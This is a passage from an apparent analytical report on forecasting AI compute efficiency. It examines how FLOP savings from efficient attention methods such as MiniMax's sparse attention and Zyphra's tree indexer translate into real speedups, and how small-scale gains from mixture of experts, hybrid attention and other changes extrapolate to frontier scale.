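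FlashAttention also changed the baseline other methods had to beat. Dao and colleagues timed it against six approximate methods on the Long Range Arena, with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 symbols. The last column divides each speedup by FlashAttention's.

| Method | Average score | Speedup over the usual software | Speedup over FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (exact) | 59.8 | 2.4× | 1× |
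| Linformer | 54.9 | 2.5× | 1.04× |
| Linear attention | 59.6 | 2.3× | 0.96× |
| Performer | 58.9 | 1.8× | 0.75× |
| Local attention | 56.0 | 1.7× | 0.71× |
| Smyrf | 57.9 | 1.7× | 0.71× |
| Reformer | 57.6 | 1.3× | 0.54× |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 59.6 | 2.8× | 1.17× |

A forecaster who accepted a 1.8× speedup for Performer in 2021 would have had to replace it with a slowdown a year later, although Performer itself had not changed. But in a separate test of attention alone, some approximate methods became faster than FlashAttention at between 512 and 1,024 tokens. The last row shows that better software can also help approximate methods. Block-sparse FlashAttention skips blocks of the table of attention scores and uses the same memory technique as the exact version, and it ran two to four times as fast on attention alone.

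Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can move asymptotically less data than FlashAttention for every size of on-chip memory, so further gains must come from other kinds of improvement. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes how FlashAttention-2 improved the way the chip divides up the work. *ZYFA* (November 2026) presented software for exact attention in 8-bit numbers on AMD's newest chips. Inside a full model, its attention step was 1.25 times as fast as AMD's default software for the language model Qwen3-8B and 1.75 times as fast for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

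The comparison for Qwen3-8B gave only 1.16× to 1.17× when the researchers timed the attention step alone, and they do not yet know why. An operation can therefore run faster or slower in isolation than it does inside a model.

These advances can shrink speedups claimed over older software. Appen's 56× speedup for Subquadratic's sparse attention was over FlashAttention-2 on an Nvidia B200. If someone achieved an improvement like ZYFA's on that chip, the speedup would fall to between 32× and 45×, unless Subquadratic's software improved too.

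### What MiniMax timed

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, reports that its method (MSA) cuts attention compute per token by 28.4× on texts of a million tokens. MSA ran prefill 14.2 times as fast as full attention and decoding 7.6 times as fast on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 made for China. On the logarithmic measure introduced earlier, 79% of the compute saving survived in prefill and 61% in decoding.

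MSA divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. Its indexer scores all the earlier tokens, as the one in DeepSeek's V3.2 does, but then gives each block the score of its best token and picks the 16 best blocks, or 2,048 tokens, for the main attention to read. Both MSA and the full attention in the comparison use 64 query heads in four groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. For a text of n tokens, with heads 128 numbers wide, the FLOPs per layer are

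full attention: 2 · 64 · 128 · n²

MSA: 4 · 128 · n² + 4 · 64 · 128 · 2,048 · n

The n² term in MSA comes from the indexer. This term is based on the assumption that the indexer's heads are also 128 numbers wide, which reproduces the published 28.4× saving at 2^20 (about a million) tokens. At that length the indexer accounts for 89% of MSA's remaining FLOPs. The saving is 16× at 128,000 tokens and about 1.9× at 8,192, and it cannot exceed 32× at any length.

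The roofline model suggests that decoding sped up by only 7.6× because its speed depends on how much data the chip reads from memory rather than on the FLOP count. To write one token with full attention, the chip must read the stored keys and values of every earlier token, which is 4 × (128 + 128) = 1,024 numbers per token. MSA's indexer reads a single shared key of 128 numbers per earlier token, and the main attention then reads 1,024 numbers for each of the 2,048 chosen tokens. At a million tokens, this is 7.9 times less data than full attention needs, very close to the measured speedup. The ratio approaches 8× for very long texts. Better software for the same design could therefore speed up decoding very little, although a smaller or lower-precision index key would help.

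Prefill is compute-bound, so the FLOP count is a better guide to its running time, but MSA still performed only half as many FLOPs per second as full attention. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to the overhead of choosing blocks, such as finding the best blocks, listing which queries chose each one and balancing the work across the chip. These steps take time but add few FLOPs. MSA also accesses memory less regularly than full attention does.

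Even this result required redesigning the software. The obvious way to run the main attention is to take each query in turn and load the blocks it has chosen, but then each block serves only the 16 query heads that share it, and the chip does about 16 FLOPs per byte. Lai and colleagues' software instead loads each block once and processes all the queries that chose it together, which raises the figure to about 85 FLOPs per byte. The H800 has the same balance of compute to memory bandwidth as the H100, so the main attention's maximum speed rose from about 5% of the chip's peak to 29%.

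The reversed order created new problems. Nearly every query chooses the first block of a text, so a scheduler has to split popular blocks into smaller jobs. Each query's result also arrives in up to 16 pieces, which another program has to combine. The team wrote a custom routine for picking the best blocks, which took 0.78 milliseconds at 128,000 tokens, compared with 3.97 milliseconds for PyTorch's standard routine.

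The team also adapted the architecture to the chip. Bigger blocks allow more FLOPs per byte, but the model can't select tokens as finely. In small tests, models with blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens had almost identical perplexity, so the team chose 128.

The headline speedups appear to cover only the attention step, not a whole model, because Lai and colleagues call them implementation speedups and specify only the attention heads. They do not name the software that ran full attention, and they report no speedup for a training run. They trained a model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and its loss curve was nearly indistinguishable from that of a full-attention model, so the method does not appear to trade quality for speed. But if the pretraining texts were only a few thousand tokens long, the method would have saved little computation according to the FLOP formula.

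### A projected speedup

In October 2026 the American start-up Zyphra described ZHA, a method with far larger savings, but nobody has yet timed it (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026, *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*). An indexer like MSA's still scores every earlier token. ZHA instead arranges the earlier tokens in a tree, summarising each small chunk of keys, then groups of summaries, and so on upwards. For each new query, it starts at the top, keeps the smallest set of summaries that holds a chosen share p of the estimated attention, and looks only at the chunks beneath those.

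Lufkin and colleagues project that, at a billion tokens, ZHA would decode 373 to 417 times as fast as full attention and 52 to 58 times as fast as MSA. They have not released optimised software, and the figures come from an extended roofline model that accounts for the time the chip takes to start each operation and for processors that sit idle when a step has too little work.

Two comparisons with measurements support the model. The team checked its predictions for full attention against 576 timings of FlashAttention on an H100, and the typical error was 13% to 17%. The model also implies that MSA would decode about seven times as fast as full attention, close to the 7.6× that MiniMax measured, although MiniMax used a different language model and a much longer text. But a tenth of the predictions were off by more than about 54%. Errors that large matter a great deal when the speedup is 2×,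 though hardly at all when it is 400×.

The model predicts a speedup of about 2× at the lengths people use today, with trees overtaking full attention at about 48,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the fastest trees in the comparison were 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast as full attention. They scored 92.7% to 96.4% on a set of retrieval and counting tasks, compared with 96.0% for full attention. One tree read only 0.38% of the earlier tokens and still scored 95.8%, but simpler trees that read more were faster because searching the tree also takes time. A forecaster who converted the 0.38% into a 260-fold speedup would have overestimated the gain by two orders of magnitude.

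The projection to a billion tokens also assumes that the number of summaries a query keeps follows the trend Lufkin and colleagues measured on texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, even though the projected text is about 15,000 times as long as the longest of these. They further assume that the model still works at that length, which they cannot test because no suitable model exists.

If a query keeps a share p = 75% of the estimated attention at each of five levels, only about 24% is left at the bottom. At a fixed p, quality must eventually suffer as trees get deeper. If p rises with depth to prevent this, the query keeps nearly everything near the top and the speedup disappears. ZHA may avoid both problems, because the share of a text that matters to each query seems to shrink as the text grows, but the evidence covers only texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

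For a forecast of the next year or two, the 400× should count for nothing and the 2× should count as an upper estimate. Measured speedups are usually smaller than projected ones because projections leave out some overhead, such as gathering scattered data for the final attention step. In MSA, similar overhead from the indexer and block selection made the prefill speedup half as large as the FLOP saving.

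### The hardware lottery

All these methods had to fit chips designed mainly for large, regular matrix multiplications. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas have often succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, whether or not they were better than their rivals.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly, and deep networks became practical only after researchers began training them on GPUs, which were built for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. A forecaster in 1995 who discounted neural networks because they ran slowly would have been right about their progress by 2000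 but would have badly underestimated it by 2015.

Losing the lottery can also be permanent. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, which don't support their unusual operations well. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test, so the argument is a reason for forecasters to be cautious in both directions, but it doesn't provide a number they can use.

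Chips in 2020 could not take advantage of unstructured sparsity, in which a network skips individual numbers scattered through a matrix. Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or specialised software would correct this. The recent attention methods are mixed evidence for that prediction. Software did improve, as MSA's routines show, but six years later sparsity still works best in regular patterns. Lai and colleagues, for example, chose blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens because it is hard to run a separate choice of tokens for every head efficiently on a GPU.

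Most recent work on designing architectures and hardware together has changed the architecture to suit the chip. MSA's team, which included a researcher from Nvidia, chose the block size and number of blocks to match the GPU's matrix units and their own selection routine. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* takes the same approach for ordinary processors. Changing the chip to suit the architecture is slow and expensive. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore prefer operations that are already popular, which today means matrix multiplication and full attention.

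### Estimating the discount from FLOPs alone

When a developer reports only FLOPs, it is best to count the bytes as well. A forecaster can usually do this from the description of the method by adding up the stored numbers that each step must read and write. Dividing FLOPs by the chip's peak speed and bytes by its bandwidth gives two times, and the longer one is the estimate. For MSA's decoding, this estimate came within 4% of the measured speedup. The method works less well for prefill, where the time spent organising the work matters more than either FLOPs or bytes.

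If the description is too vague for that, measured cases give a rough range. All three are for attention alone at a million tokens.

| Method and phase | Saving in FLOPs | Measured speedup | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subquadratic's SSA, attention step | 62.8× | 56× | 97% |
| MSA, prefill | 28.4× | 14.2× | 79% |
| MSA, decoding | 28.4× | 7.6× | 61% |

These are favourable cases. Both companies wrote special software for their methods, and developers are less likely to publish disappointing timings. I don't expect an average method to do better than MSA. For a method with optimised software but no published timings, surviving shares of 60% for decoding and 80% for prefill are reasonable guesses, so a 10× saving in FLOPs becomes a speedup of about 4× and 6× respectively. Without optimised software, the speedup today is probably close to 1×, as it was for most approximate methods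 once FlashAttention appeared.

The formula for attention's share of the whole model converts these figures into overall speedups. At 131,072 tokens and a width of 4,096, a 10× saving on attention would make the whole model 4.1 times as fast if speed depended only on FLOPs. The 6× figure gives about 3.4×, and the 4× figure gives 2.7×. Forecasts of pretraining should use the prefill figure, because pretraining also processes whole texts at once, although nobody has published a timing of the training step for either method. The lower figure suits reinforcement learning on long tasks better, because that consists largely of decoding.

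The discount for slow hardware is usually smaller than the discounts for weak baselines and short texts. If effective compute grows 5× a year, the difference between 28.4× and 14.2× moves the forecast date for reaching a threshold by about five months, and the difference between 28.4× and 7.6× moves it by about ten. Even these shifts apply only to work dominated by attention over a million tokens.

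How quickly the discount should fade depends on what causes it. Missing software is the easiest cause to fix. Lai and colleagues released their inference software along with the method, and a large laboratory with a strong reason to use a new design can write its own. A forecaster could reasonably let this part of the discount shrink over about a year, but only for methods that large developers have begun to use.

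If a method needs an operation that current chips handle badly, its saved operations take longer to become saved time. Chip development takes two to three years and starts only after a chip company decides that the method will last. A forecast should therefore leave this discount unchanged for at least three years, and permanently if nobody adopts the method.

The shortage of memory bandwidth may get worse with time. Between the A100 and the H100, the number of FLOPs per byte loaded from memory needed to keep the chip busy nearly doubled. If that trend continues, a method that saves FLOPs but not bytes will lose more of its advantage on each new chip and should be discounted more heavily. Methods that move less data, such as FlashAttention, would become more valuable.

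## Extrapolating a small-scale gain to frontier scale

Each 1.2-billion-parameter model in the Tencent test took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, so a frontier run of 10^26 FLOPs would be about 600,000 times as large. A gain can grow severalfold or disappear over such a range, and a forecaster has to judge which is more likely from how the gain changed between small runs.

### The gain as a function of compute

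The gain formula given earlier comes from setting the two methods' losses equal. When both train on the same text, L_min is the same for both, and the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), so it changes with compute unless the exponents are equal. If the old exponent is 0.08 and the new one is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, and 10,000 times the compute multiplies it by 6.3. If the old exponent is 0.085 instead, the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller, the gain grows as C^0.15, and the same increase in compute multiplies it by only 4.

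In this formula C is the old method's compute. Someone forecasting effective compute usually knows the compute that a laboratory will spend on the new method, C′, and wants to know how much the old one would have needed to match it. They therefore need the gain in terms of C′, which grows as C′^(α_new/α_old − 1). In the example that is C′^0.25, so 10,000 times the compute multiplies the gain by 10, or by 5 with the smaller gap.

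Only the ratio of the exponents matters, but a forecaster needs to know it precisely, because over six orders of magnitude an error of 0.05 in the ratio changes the extrapolated gain by about a factor of 2. Exponents from different studies differ too much to give that precision. The two fits to ordinary Transformers mentioned earlier gave 0.093 and 0.154. Both exponents have to come from one team that trained both methods on the same data and tuned both at every size.

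### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues made such a comparison by training LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text as the small Transformers described earlier, in pieces of 128 tokens. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a curve to the best rates. They then fitted a scaling law to each design's best results, using only the data above 10^16 FLOPs.

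The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew quickly with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77×. The fitted exponents imply that the gain grows about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. A researcher who had measured only the 7.9× gain and assumed it was constant would have underestimated the gain at 2017 compute levels by a factor of about ten.

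The lines fit the data very well, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.001 or narrower on the exponents, but the data cover a short range. By the formula C = 6ND, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOPs, but on the fitted line an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 to reach the lower of the two losses. So even the 29× figure probably depends on extending the LSTM's line beyond its data. To cover the models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extend both lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly five orders of magnitude past their largest run.

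They also tested how much the result depends on the slopes by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. Their central estimate of the total gain over the LSTM at 2023 compute, including several other advances, is 3,360×. Holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value gave totals from 485× to 35,860×, while holding the coefficient a fixed instead gave totals from 17× to 2.16 million×. The wider range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the slope while keeping a fixed also changes the predicted loss inside the range where it had already been measured. The narrower range still spans a factor of 74. The assumed irreducible loss mattered much less, and values from 1.6 to 2.2 gave similar totals.

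Two outside estimates provide a rough check on the 77×. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 60×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain at 20× to 50×, based on 2017 machine translation results in which the smaller of two Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs and did at least as well as the best rival, which used 7.7 × 10^19. If these estimates are right, the extrapolated figure is too high by a factor of 1.3 to 4, a fairly small error for an extrapolation of about two orders of magnitude. Neither estimate tests the further extrapolation to 2023.

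The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Few researchers have studied how to scale them, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. They cite the precedent of SGD, an older optimiser that long seemed unsuited to Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam. Testing on short texts, however, probably understates the Transformer's advantage, since an LSTM's fixed-size memory should be a greater handicap on longer ones. The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research group Forethought, an earlier version gave 6×, 28× and 91× where the current one gives 7.9×, 29× and 77×.

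Most other changes to the Transformer do not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer that undid four changes made since 2017, including the gated feed-forward network and rotary position encoding. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so they treat the combined gain of 1.33× as scale-invariant. That is reasonable, but taken literally, the difference in exponents would multiply the gain by 1.5 over four orders of magnitude and by 2.8 over ten. The choice between SGD and AdamW also made little difference to the exponent.

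### A gain that disappears at one size

A gain can also change with scale without following a power law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a recipe for dividing a compute budget, C, between a larger model and more training text. It put most of any extra compute into the model, whose size grew as C^0.73 while the text grew only as C^0.27. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at roughly equal rates.

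Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is correct and derive a formula for the compute a developer would save by switching from the Kaplan recipe to the Chinchilla recipe. The formula gives a gain of 2.6× at 10^16 FLOPs, about 1× at 10^19, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. The two recipes prescribe nearly the same model at around 10^19 FLOPs, so a careful experiment at that size would have shown almost no gain. These savings apply to laboratories that followed the Kaplan recipe exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

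### Tests at two sizes

Measuring a gain at two model sizes is the test for scale dependence that takes the least compute. Sanderson and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They added one technique at a time and counted how many steps the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. Before the test, they had classed sparse attention and multi-query attention (in which all the query heads share one set of keys and values) as compute-dependent. They expected the other techniques to help equally at every scale.

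| Technique | Expected to depend on compute | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | yes | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | yes | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | no | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | no | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | no | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three combined | no | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But neither beat the baseline, so the test leaves open whether they would help at larger scales. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, falling from 3.48× to 1.80× when the model roughly doubled in size. Measured in logarithms, 47% of the gain survived.

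These figures are rough. FlashAttention is exact, so its true gain in steps is 1×, and the measured 1.06× reflects noise. The gains for the larger model conflict with the losses in the same table. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline 3.542, so sparse attention must have matched the baseline's loss before the run ended. By the paper's definition, its gain should be above 1×. The same is true of multi-query attention, by a smaller margin. The runs were only a twelfth as long as full training. A forecaster can detect a large change from two sizes this close together, but can't estimate how fast a gain grows.

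### Mixture of experts

Published estimates of the gain from mixture of experts (MoE) differ by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE themselves, but took a gain of 2× from the literature and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought argues that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute, and cites two studies that found 7× at 10^22 FLOPs and 20× at 10^20.

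The 7× comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team trained more than 300 models and calculated how much compute a dense model (one without experts) would need to match each MoE model's loss. They first found the best learning rates and the best split of compute between model size and training text for both kinds of model. They varied the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token, from 100% down to 0.8%. At every compute budget up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, fewer active experts gave a lower loss, and for a given design the gain grew with the budget.

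Their fitted formula predicts a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOPs for a model with about 3% of its experts active. To check this, they trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This tests the formula outside its fitted range, but with only one pair of models.

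If the formula's logarithm of compute is base 10, which closely reproduces the published 7×, this design's gain is multiplied by about 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute and would be about 17× at 10^26 FLOPs. If training compute grows 5× a year, the rising MoE gain alone would add about 18% a year to effective compute. A yearly term for algorithmic progress may already include this growth.

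Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, the source of the 20×, also found that the gap between MoE and dense models widens with model size and training budget. They concentrated on granularity, G, which rises as developers divide the same parameters into more and smaller experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives their law as

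L(N, D, G) = c + (g/G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Smaller experts reduce the coefficient of the model-size term but do not change the exponents. If a dense model obeys the same law with a larger coefficient K, and developers always divide compute optimally between N and D, the gain is (K_dense/K_MoE)^(1/α) at every budget. Under these assumptions, the gain grows only if developers keep making the experts smaller as budgets rise, and it stops growing when g/G^γ becomes negligible. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts changes mainly the constants rather than the exponents.

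The two teams disagree about granularity. In the experiments of Tian and colleagues, making experts smaller reduced the loss until granularity reached about 12, by their own definition, and then the loss rose again. This best value hardly changed with the compute budget. They attribute the growth of the gain to the activation ratio and the compute budget. Both teams report a growing gain, but their different explanations imply different limits.

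Part of the dispute is about what a fair comparison should hold equal. An MoE model usually has many more total parameters than a comparable dense model, so it takes up more memory. It also does best with more training text, which the Ling team's fits put at 1.5 times the dense amount at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.4 times at 10^26. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the gain remains when total parameters, compute and text are all the same.

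The gain was small when the models had equal total parameters and training compute but different amounts of training text. Among models with 2 billion parameters trained with about 9 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best MoE model used 20% of its parameters for each token. Its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute over this short range, the gain was equivalent to about 1.4 times the compute. The MoE model needed 4.6 times as much text to achieve it.

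Li and colleagues then also gave both kinds of model the same amount of distinct text, training the MoE models on it several times. The MoE models still beat the dense ones, though by less. Some repetition did no harm, but more than two passes made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, especially on knowledge tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 32.9 without repetition to 24.6 with it.

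MoE did better on downstream tests. At 7 billion parameters and without repetition, the MoE model beat a dense model with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of the 16 tests in Li and colleagues' table. They included a second baseline with roughly double the compute because MoE training usually achieves a smaller share of the chips' peak speed.

| Comparison | What it holds equal | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, from the literature | varies | up to 2× |
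| Li and colleagues, 9 × 10^20 FLOPs | total parameters and compute | about 1.4× |
| Tian and colleagues, 10^22 FLOPs | training text and loss | over 7× |
| Krajewski and colleagues, as Forethought reports them, 10^20 FLOPs | loss | 20× |

A forecast that counts training FLOPs should use a comparison that leaves the total number of parameters free, because memory is not part of training compute. This favours the 7× figure over the equal-resource result. But the 7× figure assumes that developers have enough good text for training, and a laboratory without enough would gain less. The 20× figure is harder to accept, because the Ling team's formula gives only about 4× at the same compute. A forecaster who needs one number for 10^22 FLOPs could reasonably use 5×. The 2× estimate is probably too low, mainly because it mixes comparisons that measure different things and assumes no growth.

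### Hybrid attention

Hybrid models raise the same problem, but there is less agreement about the direction. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a full-attention Transformer with six hybrids in which every second layer used an efficient method: a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three recurrent methods, including Mamba-2. They trained all seven models at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters, excluding the embedding tables (which turn tokens into vectors). The training texts were 16,000 tokens long, and the models trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

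Qiao and colleagues extended the loss curves of all seven designs to 0.48 billion parameters, where the curves almost coincided. They trained only two designs at that size, full attention and the 128-token window, and both matched their predicted curves. For the other five, the overlap is extrapolated from models of 65 million parameters or fewer, and the extrapolation matched the results at 104 million parameters.

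The hybrids did differ in their ability on long texts, which Qiao and colleagues tracked with a version of perplexity that correlates strongly with long-text benchmarks. Early in training they were far apart, and the one with the 2,048-token window was the worst. With more training, they all approached the level of full attention.

Their explanation is that the full-attention layers do nearly all the long-range retrieval. Limiting those layers to the most recent 2,048 tokens made long-text performance collapse, while the same limit on the efficient layers hardly mattered. The efficient layers affect how soon the full-attention layers learn to retrieve distant information. A large window in the efficient layers already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little practice at distant retrieval.

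A comparison at one small size would have given the wrong ranking. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the 128-token hybrid scored 35.3 and full attention scored 25.1 when each model had about 0.2 billion total parameters. At about 0.7 billion, the hybrid scored 46.1 and full attention scored 47.2.

*Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Ant Group's Ling team, covers the team's Ring-linear models and reports a more favourable result for hybrids. The team fitted curves of loss against training FLOPs and found that a hybrid with equal numbers of linear and full-attention layers reached lower loss than full attention at every budget. Designs with seven linear layers for each full one did well at high budgets, so the team used that ratio in its 104-billion-parameter model and four to one in its 16-billion-parameter model.

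The two results are compatible if the hybrids learn equally well from each token but use fewer FLOPs to process it. Qiao and colleagues plotted loss against the number of training tokens for models of equal size, while Han and colleagues plotted it against FLOPs. If the hybrids match the loss of the other models at the same number of tokens, they reach a lower loss for the same FLOPs whenever attention takes up a noticeable share of the compute.

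If that is the explanation, the saving at a given text length should shrink as models grow, because attention's share of the FLOPs falls with width. By the formula given earlier, replacing half the attention saves about 1.5× on texts of 16,384 tokens in a model of width 1,280, but only about 1.14× in a model of width 8,192. Han and colleagues write that linear attention gives a clear benefit only beyond 8,000 tokens, that most pretraining uses 4,000 to 8,000, and that MoE limits the savings further.

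Some of the hybrid advantage may still be a real gain in quality. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Hybrids using each of the four linear methods tested reached a lower loss than full attention with the same optimiser. With Muon, the best hybrid reached 2.273 and full attention reached 2.349. But each result is from one run, and in a separate tuning test full attention was the most sensitive to learning rate. Tuning matters for linear attention too, as Han and colleagues lowered its training loss by about 0.04 just by changing how fast memory fades in different attention heads. For frontier pretraining, a forecaster has more reason to expect a hybrid to match full attention's loss than to keep the lead seen in small runs.

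### Gains that fade

Cerruti and colleagues also report a gain that appears to shrink with scale. They added a route that lets each linear-attention layer pass the value it writes to its memory directly to all later layers. In one architecture, Gated DeltaNet, this lowered the loss of a 350-million-parameter model by 0.0103 after 1 billion training tokens and by 0.0059 after 15 billion. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.0019. In the simpler DeltaNet, the benefit fell from 0.0119 after 1 billion tokens to 0.0016 after 15 billion. They think the route supplies information that a small or undertrained memory has not yet learned to capture.

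The differences in loss exaggerate how much the gains fade. A compute-equivalent gain depends on the share of the removable loss that a method cuts, and the removable loss shrinks as models improve. If the irreducible loss on this data were 1.5, Gated DeltaNet's cut would go from 0.8% to 0.7% to 0.3%. If it were 1.9, the cut would stay between 1.1% and 1.3%. The DeltaNet gain fades on either assumption. A forecaster should convert loss differences into compute before deciding whether a gain is growing or fading. All the loss differences here come from single runs, and most are smaller than Cerruti and colleagues consider meaningful.

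Data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training, is not an architecture, but it shows why some gains should shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them, and a large enough run needs the extra tokens. Muon's shrinking speedup over AdamW may be another example, although the speedup did not vanish in the later Nvidia runs.

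### Signs at small scale

A gain is likely to grow with scale when the old method has a limit that matters more as models improve, such as the LSTM's fixed-size memory or a dense model's need to use every parameter for every token. Good evidence of growth is a compute-equivalent gain that rises at each of three or more sizes, spread over at least two orders of magnitude, with the baseline retuned each time. A method that hurts a tiny model and hurts a slightly larger one less is a weaker candidate for growth, because its gain may level off at 1×, which is no gain at all.

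Gains from changing how each layer rescales or transforms its numbers seem more likely to hold at larger scale, as the similar exponents of the retro and modern Transformers suggest. Parallel scaling lines in a small experiment are a sign that a gain will hold. A forecaster who sees them can carry the measured gain forward unchanged, but should allow for instability like HybridNorm's at 3 billion parameters.

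Gains are more likely to fade than to last when a method supplies something that a larger or longer-trained model learns for itself. Examples are S4's lead on the Long Range Arena, which came from its special starting values, and the hybrids' early lead on long texts. An inexpensive test is to train both methods several times longer at the same size and see whether the gap closes. If it does, it will probably close at larger sizes too. A developer who reports only short runs leaves out the evidence needed to tell a lasting gain from a temporary one.

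Published gains probably include too many that shrink with scale, because most researchers can run only small experiments and publish what helps small models. Forethought points out that a method whose gain grows with compute becomes easier to find as experiments grow, because its advantage eventually becomes too large for tuning to hide. The gains that matter most at the frontier may therefore first appear in experiments at large laboratories, which publish little about them.

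## Checking what large laboratories kept and dropped

Large laboratories publish few of their experiments, but many release models whose design anyone can inspect, and their design choices are evidence of which methods work. A laboratory that builds a new kind of attention into its next flagship model risks the whole training run, while a researcher who only publishes the method loses little if it later fails. The model size and token count in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) imply that MiniMax used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs to pretrain its M2 model, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used for each 1.2-billion-parameter model in the Tencent test. Before committing that much compute, a laboratory compares the new method with a baseline that its own staff have tuned.

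It also runs into problems that small experiments never produce. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one at the Russian company Yandex, which used small runs to predict the best learning rate for an 80-billion-parameter model. In a preliminary run at that rate, the outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers grew rapidly and the loss jumped, though smaller models had trained normally. To reproduce the failure with less compute, the team had to remove layers while keeping the full width. It fixed the problem with a small penalty on large outputs.

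### What adoption can't tell a forecaster

Developers of the best models disclose the least about their designs. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, whose designs are not public (Kimi, 2026). Failed methods are even harder to learn about. MiniMax described one of its own in detail partly because it had accidentally left the method's code in a public release, and users asked why the model didn't use it.

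Laboratories also have different budgets. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, points out in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that nobody with unlimited compute would bother with efficient attention. Sun sees the whole field as a race to save compute. A laboratory short of chips may therefore accept a small loss of quality that one with more chips would reject.

Finally, a laboratory may adopt a method because it saves compute in serving, even if it saves almost none in pretraining. Yandex's model uses full attention in 12 of its 48 layers and a form of linear attention in the other 36. About 97% of its pretraining tokens came in pieces of only 8,192 tokens. By the FLOP formula given earlier, removing all attention compute from those 36 layers would reduce pretraining compute at that length by at most 1.35×, or 1.2× with software that skips unneeded comparisons. At 131,072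 tokens, the saving could reach about 3×. Yandex's choice is good evidence that the hybrid does little harm and helps on long texts, but weak evidence of a compute-equivalent gain in pretraining.

### MiniMax's changes of mind

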